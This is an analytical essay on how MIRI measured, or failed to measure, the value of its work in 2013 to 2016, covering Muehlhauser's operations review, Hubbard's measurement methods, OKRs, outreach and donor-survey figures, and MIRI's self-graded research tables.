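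The idea appealed to at least one prospective donor. Four days after the operations review appeared, Wildeford (2013) wrote in *Where I'm giving and why* that he was excited about MIRI's commitment to lean methods. He was a college student who planned to save most of his donations until he knew more, and he wanted to know whether groups like MIRI monitored and evaluated their work well. Theoretical work worried him most, because people can easily do it without learning from it and "end up spinning in circles".

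Muehlhauser replied in a comment that MIRI had not yet implemented much of those plans, and linked to the operations review. This was candid, since he was correcting a potential donor's good opinion of MIRI. Wildeford then asked how MIRI was using its workshops to learn, and what it had learned.

The workshops were the closest MIRI came to a lean experiment. After the three-week workshop in April 2013, MIRI switched to one-week workshops with 8 to 13 people. In the Friendly AI part of the review, Muehlhauser wrote that the July workshop made less progress per day than the April one. This was his impression, since MIRI had no unit for measuring progress.

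### Time and deadlines

Muehlhauser attributed the lack of metrics to a shortage of executive time and to his never having set deadlines for the work. He thought that working out how to measure MIRI's goals needed a lot of senior attention. His reasons for not setting deadlines, which he called poor, were that the task of "figuring out how to measure progress" had felt too abstract for a useful deadline and that MIRI's direct work had usually felt more urgent.

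The second cause makes the first less convincing, because if other work took priority over measurement whenever it felt more urgent, extra hours would probably have gone to the next urgent task. Muehlhauser also found time for a lot of writing in 2013. MIRI credited him with five long analysis posts and ten short ones that year, and estimated that a long post typically took 10 to 60 hours and a short one 5 to 25. That comes to between 100 and 550 hours, although other staff may have done part of the work. He could have spent some of that time on metrics if he had put them first.

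### Whether more time would have been enough

Muehlhauser also described MIRI's goals as hard to measure. He knew a good deal about measurement. In August 2013, his *How to Measure Anything* (Muehlhauser, 2013) summarized a book of the same name by Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who measures things that businesses consider intangible, such as public image. Hubbard counts any observation that reduces uncertainty as a measurement, however rough.

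He also thinks people need less data than they expect. If someone picks five members of a large group at random, there is a 93.75 percent chance that the group's median lies between the lowest and highest of the five. The median falls outside that range only when all five are on the same side of it, which happens one time in 16.

One purpose of the workshops was to get more researchers working on MIRI's problems. Muehlhauser later wrote that they had led to less independent work than he had hoped, but he did not say how much less. MIRI could have picked five of the year's 35 participants at random and asked how many hours they had spent on its problems since attending. That would have given a rough answer and taken very little executive time.

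The value of the research itself was much harder to measure. Hubbard starts from a decision and asks what a wrong choice would cost. In one of his examples, an advertising campaign has a 60 percent chance of making $40 million and a 40 percent chance of losing $5 million. The company should run the campaign. Its expected loss from being wrong is 40 percent of $5 million, or $2 million, so it should pay no more than that to learn in advance whether the campaign will work.

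MIRI's biggest decision was whether to devote itself to the mathematics of Friendly AI. A wrong choice would waste most of its budget, so better information was valuable. But unlike an advertiser, who can soon see whether a campaign worked, MIRI might have to wait decades to learn whether its mathematics had helped anyone build a safe AI.

Even progress on a single problem is hard to define. One reader of the summary proposed measuring progress in mathematical research by how much the expected remaining work falls. Another objected that a valuable discovery can show that more work remains than anyone thought.

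Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, also found MIRI's work "especially difficult to evaluate" when it considered funding MIRI in 2016. It set up a fairly extensive review of five of MIRI's best papers and results, and recommended a $500,000 grant despite strong reservations about the research. More executive time would probably have given MIRI better numbers on its workshops and outreach, but not a reliable measure of its research.

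### Objectives, key results and three remedies

By December 2013 MIRI was experimenting with "OKRs and KPIs", a framework that Muehlhauser said Intel, Google and other companies used. OKR stands for "objectives and key results". According to Google's *Set goals with OKRs*, the investor John Doerr learned the method from Andy Grove at Intel and introduced it to Google's leaders around 2000.

An objective is an ambitious goal, and about three measurable key results show whether a team has reached it. Google's teams grade each key result from 0 to 1, usually every quarter, and take a rough average. They aim for 0.6 to 0.7, because a team that always scores 1 has set its goals too low. Key performance indicators (KPIs) are numbers that an organization tracks over time.

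Here is an invented example for a research workshop. The objective is to make progress on the Löbian obstacle, one of MIRI's problems in mathematical logic. There are three key results:

- Two outside logicians judge a result from the workshop to be new and worth publishing.
- Three participants are still working on the problem three months later.
- MIRI offers one participant a job.

The grades are 1 if the logicians approve a result, 0.67 if two participants carry on, and 0 if nobody gets an offer, and these average about 0.56. A suitable KPI would be the number of people outside MIRI who work on its problems each month.

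Google advises teams to write key results that describe outcomes, not activities. "Hold a one-week workshop for eight people" would be a bad key result, because MIRI could hold the workshop without learning anything about the Löbian obstacle. But it is easy to describe activities by mistake, and one of Google's own sample key results is to speak at three industry events.

OKRs come with the deadlines that Muehlhauser had failed to set, because someone has to grade them every quarter. They were less help in deciding what counts as valuable research, a judgment that two logicians have to make in the invented example.

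Muehlhauser also listed three things he was doing to improve. He was delegating more, giving metrics and experiments priority over some direct work, and setting regular deadlines for concrete steps. He did not say which direct work would have to wait. The deadlines were probably the most useful of the three, because they forced him to turn an abstract task into specific ones. Delegation could only free up time, and he thought the executives had to do much of the work on metrics themselves.

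### Activity and value

Muehlhauser gave many figures in the later parts of the review, but most of them measured activity. For outreach, MIRI reported that its new website had averaged 28,613 visitors a month since March 2013, almost twice the old site's 14,843. The newsletter had grown from 9,152 subscribers to 10,024. MIRI's Facebook page had about 5,000 likes, but Muehlhauser thought this count was inflated by two unexplained surges. He wrote that it was difficult to measure how much the outreach contributed to MIRI's long-term goals.

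He came closer to measuring value when he looked at what people did after MIRI's talks. Some donations had come from its talks at the Effective Altruism Summit, a meeting of people who try to do good as efficiently as possible. He had no specific evidence that MIRI's other talks on AI had done more than keep it in touch with existing supporters, and he counted this as some evidence against their value.

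His best measurement was of how many readers the paperbacks of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long work of fan fiction, brought in. MIRI had given away more than 2,500 paperbacks of the opening chapters. They stopped in the middle of chapter 17, so anyone who wanted to read on would go to that chapter on the website. Chapter 17 had unusually many visitors, and from this he estimated that the paperbacks brought in 100 to 400 readers a month.

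Muehlhauser also asked people who had started to help MIRI how they first found it, and the most common answer was the Harry Potter story. MIRI later surveyed nearly every donor who had given more than $3,000 in 2013. Of the roughly 35 who replied, 21 had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's blog posts and only four through the story.

Both results could be right, since large donors may have known MIRI for longer than its newest helpers have. But MIRI was planning to give Yudkowsky time to write more chapters, and the survey made new chapters look less useful for finding large donors.

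Nearly all the donors said they gave partly because MIRI's mission was highly important, and about half mentioned the new technical research and its results. These answers were useful for fundraising but were weak evidence that the research was good, because MIRI had asked only people who liked the organization enough to give that year.

The workshop figures had a similar weakness. MIRI had received 227 serious applications, and the median score from first-time participants was 8.5 out of 10. But someone can enjoy a week of mathematics and never return to the problem. The two researchers MIRI hired from the workshops were better evidence, because finding people to hire was one of its aims.

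Muehlhauser relied on his own judgment to assess research progress. He wrote that "subjectively, it feels to me" as if MIRI had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous 13 years combined. He added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more in those years if one included unpublished work. Counting papers would not have been a reliable measure, because papers varied in length. MIRI listed 10 technical papers and reports for 2013 and 14 for 2014, but seven of the 10 were unusually short reports that followed a single workshop.

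In February 2014, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI still had no quantitative way to measure how well its strategic and expository research met its goals. He suggested surveying the people MIRI hoped to influence. He did know that an interview with an expert took only a few hours of staff time, far less than most analysis posts, so he planned to publish at least four interviews a month.

MIRI beat that target, with 54 interviews in 2014, even though it decided midway through the year to give them lower priority because of "apparent diminishing returns". This was the kind of feedback loop Muehlhauser wanted, because MIRI tried something that took few resources and cut back when it seemed to be working less well. But MIRI had to guess how valuable the interviews were, since it knew only the resources they took.

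### What MIRI did next

Muehlhauser did not mention OKRs in MIRI's mid-2014 strategic plan or in its review of that year. MIRI does not appear to have published any results from the trial, so the outcome is unknown. MIRI may have kept using OKRs internally.

MIRI reviewed 2014 in a single post. Muehlhauser explained that 2013 had been an unusually complicated year, and that the five-part review of it "simply took more effort to produce than it was worth". Switching to a single post was a reasonable way to save executive time, although it gave outsiders less detail about how MIRI worked.

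Under Soares, MIRI tried a simpler way to judge its research. *2015 in review* (Bourgon, 2016) compared the year's progress in five areas with MIRI's expectations. Soares explained in a 2016 MIRI strategy update that the expectations and ratings were his own. Bourgon repeated the comparison in MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017).

| Research area | Expected, 2015 | Actual, 2015 | Expected, 2016 | Actual, 2016 |
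|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Modest | Sizable | Sizable | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | Modest | Modest | Limited | Modest to strong |
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | Limited | Limited | Modest | Weak to modest |

These ratings are as subjective as Muehlhauser's, and MIRI was grading its own work. By contrast, MIRI acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's reviews of its papers were "generally quite critical". Soares also did not publish his 2016 forecasts until August, though he said he had made them earlier in the year.

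MIRI learned something when one of its written forecasts turned out to be wrong. It had expected little from Vingean reflection, the study of how a system can trust another that reasons at least as well as it does. Then logical induction, a new method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, solved several of the open problems in that area.

MIRI's work on error tolerance, which includes designing systems that accept correction, fell short two years in a row. In 2016 this was partly because staff had spent so much time writing up earlier results. Soares considered spending that much time on writing one of the year's main mistakes, and MIRI planned to spend less time on papers in 2017.
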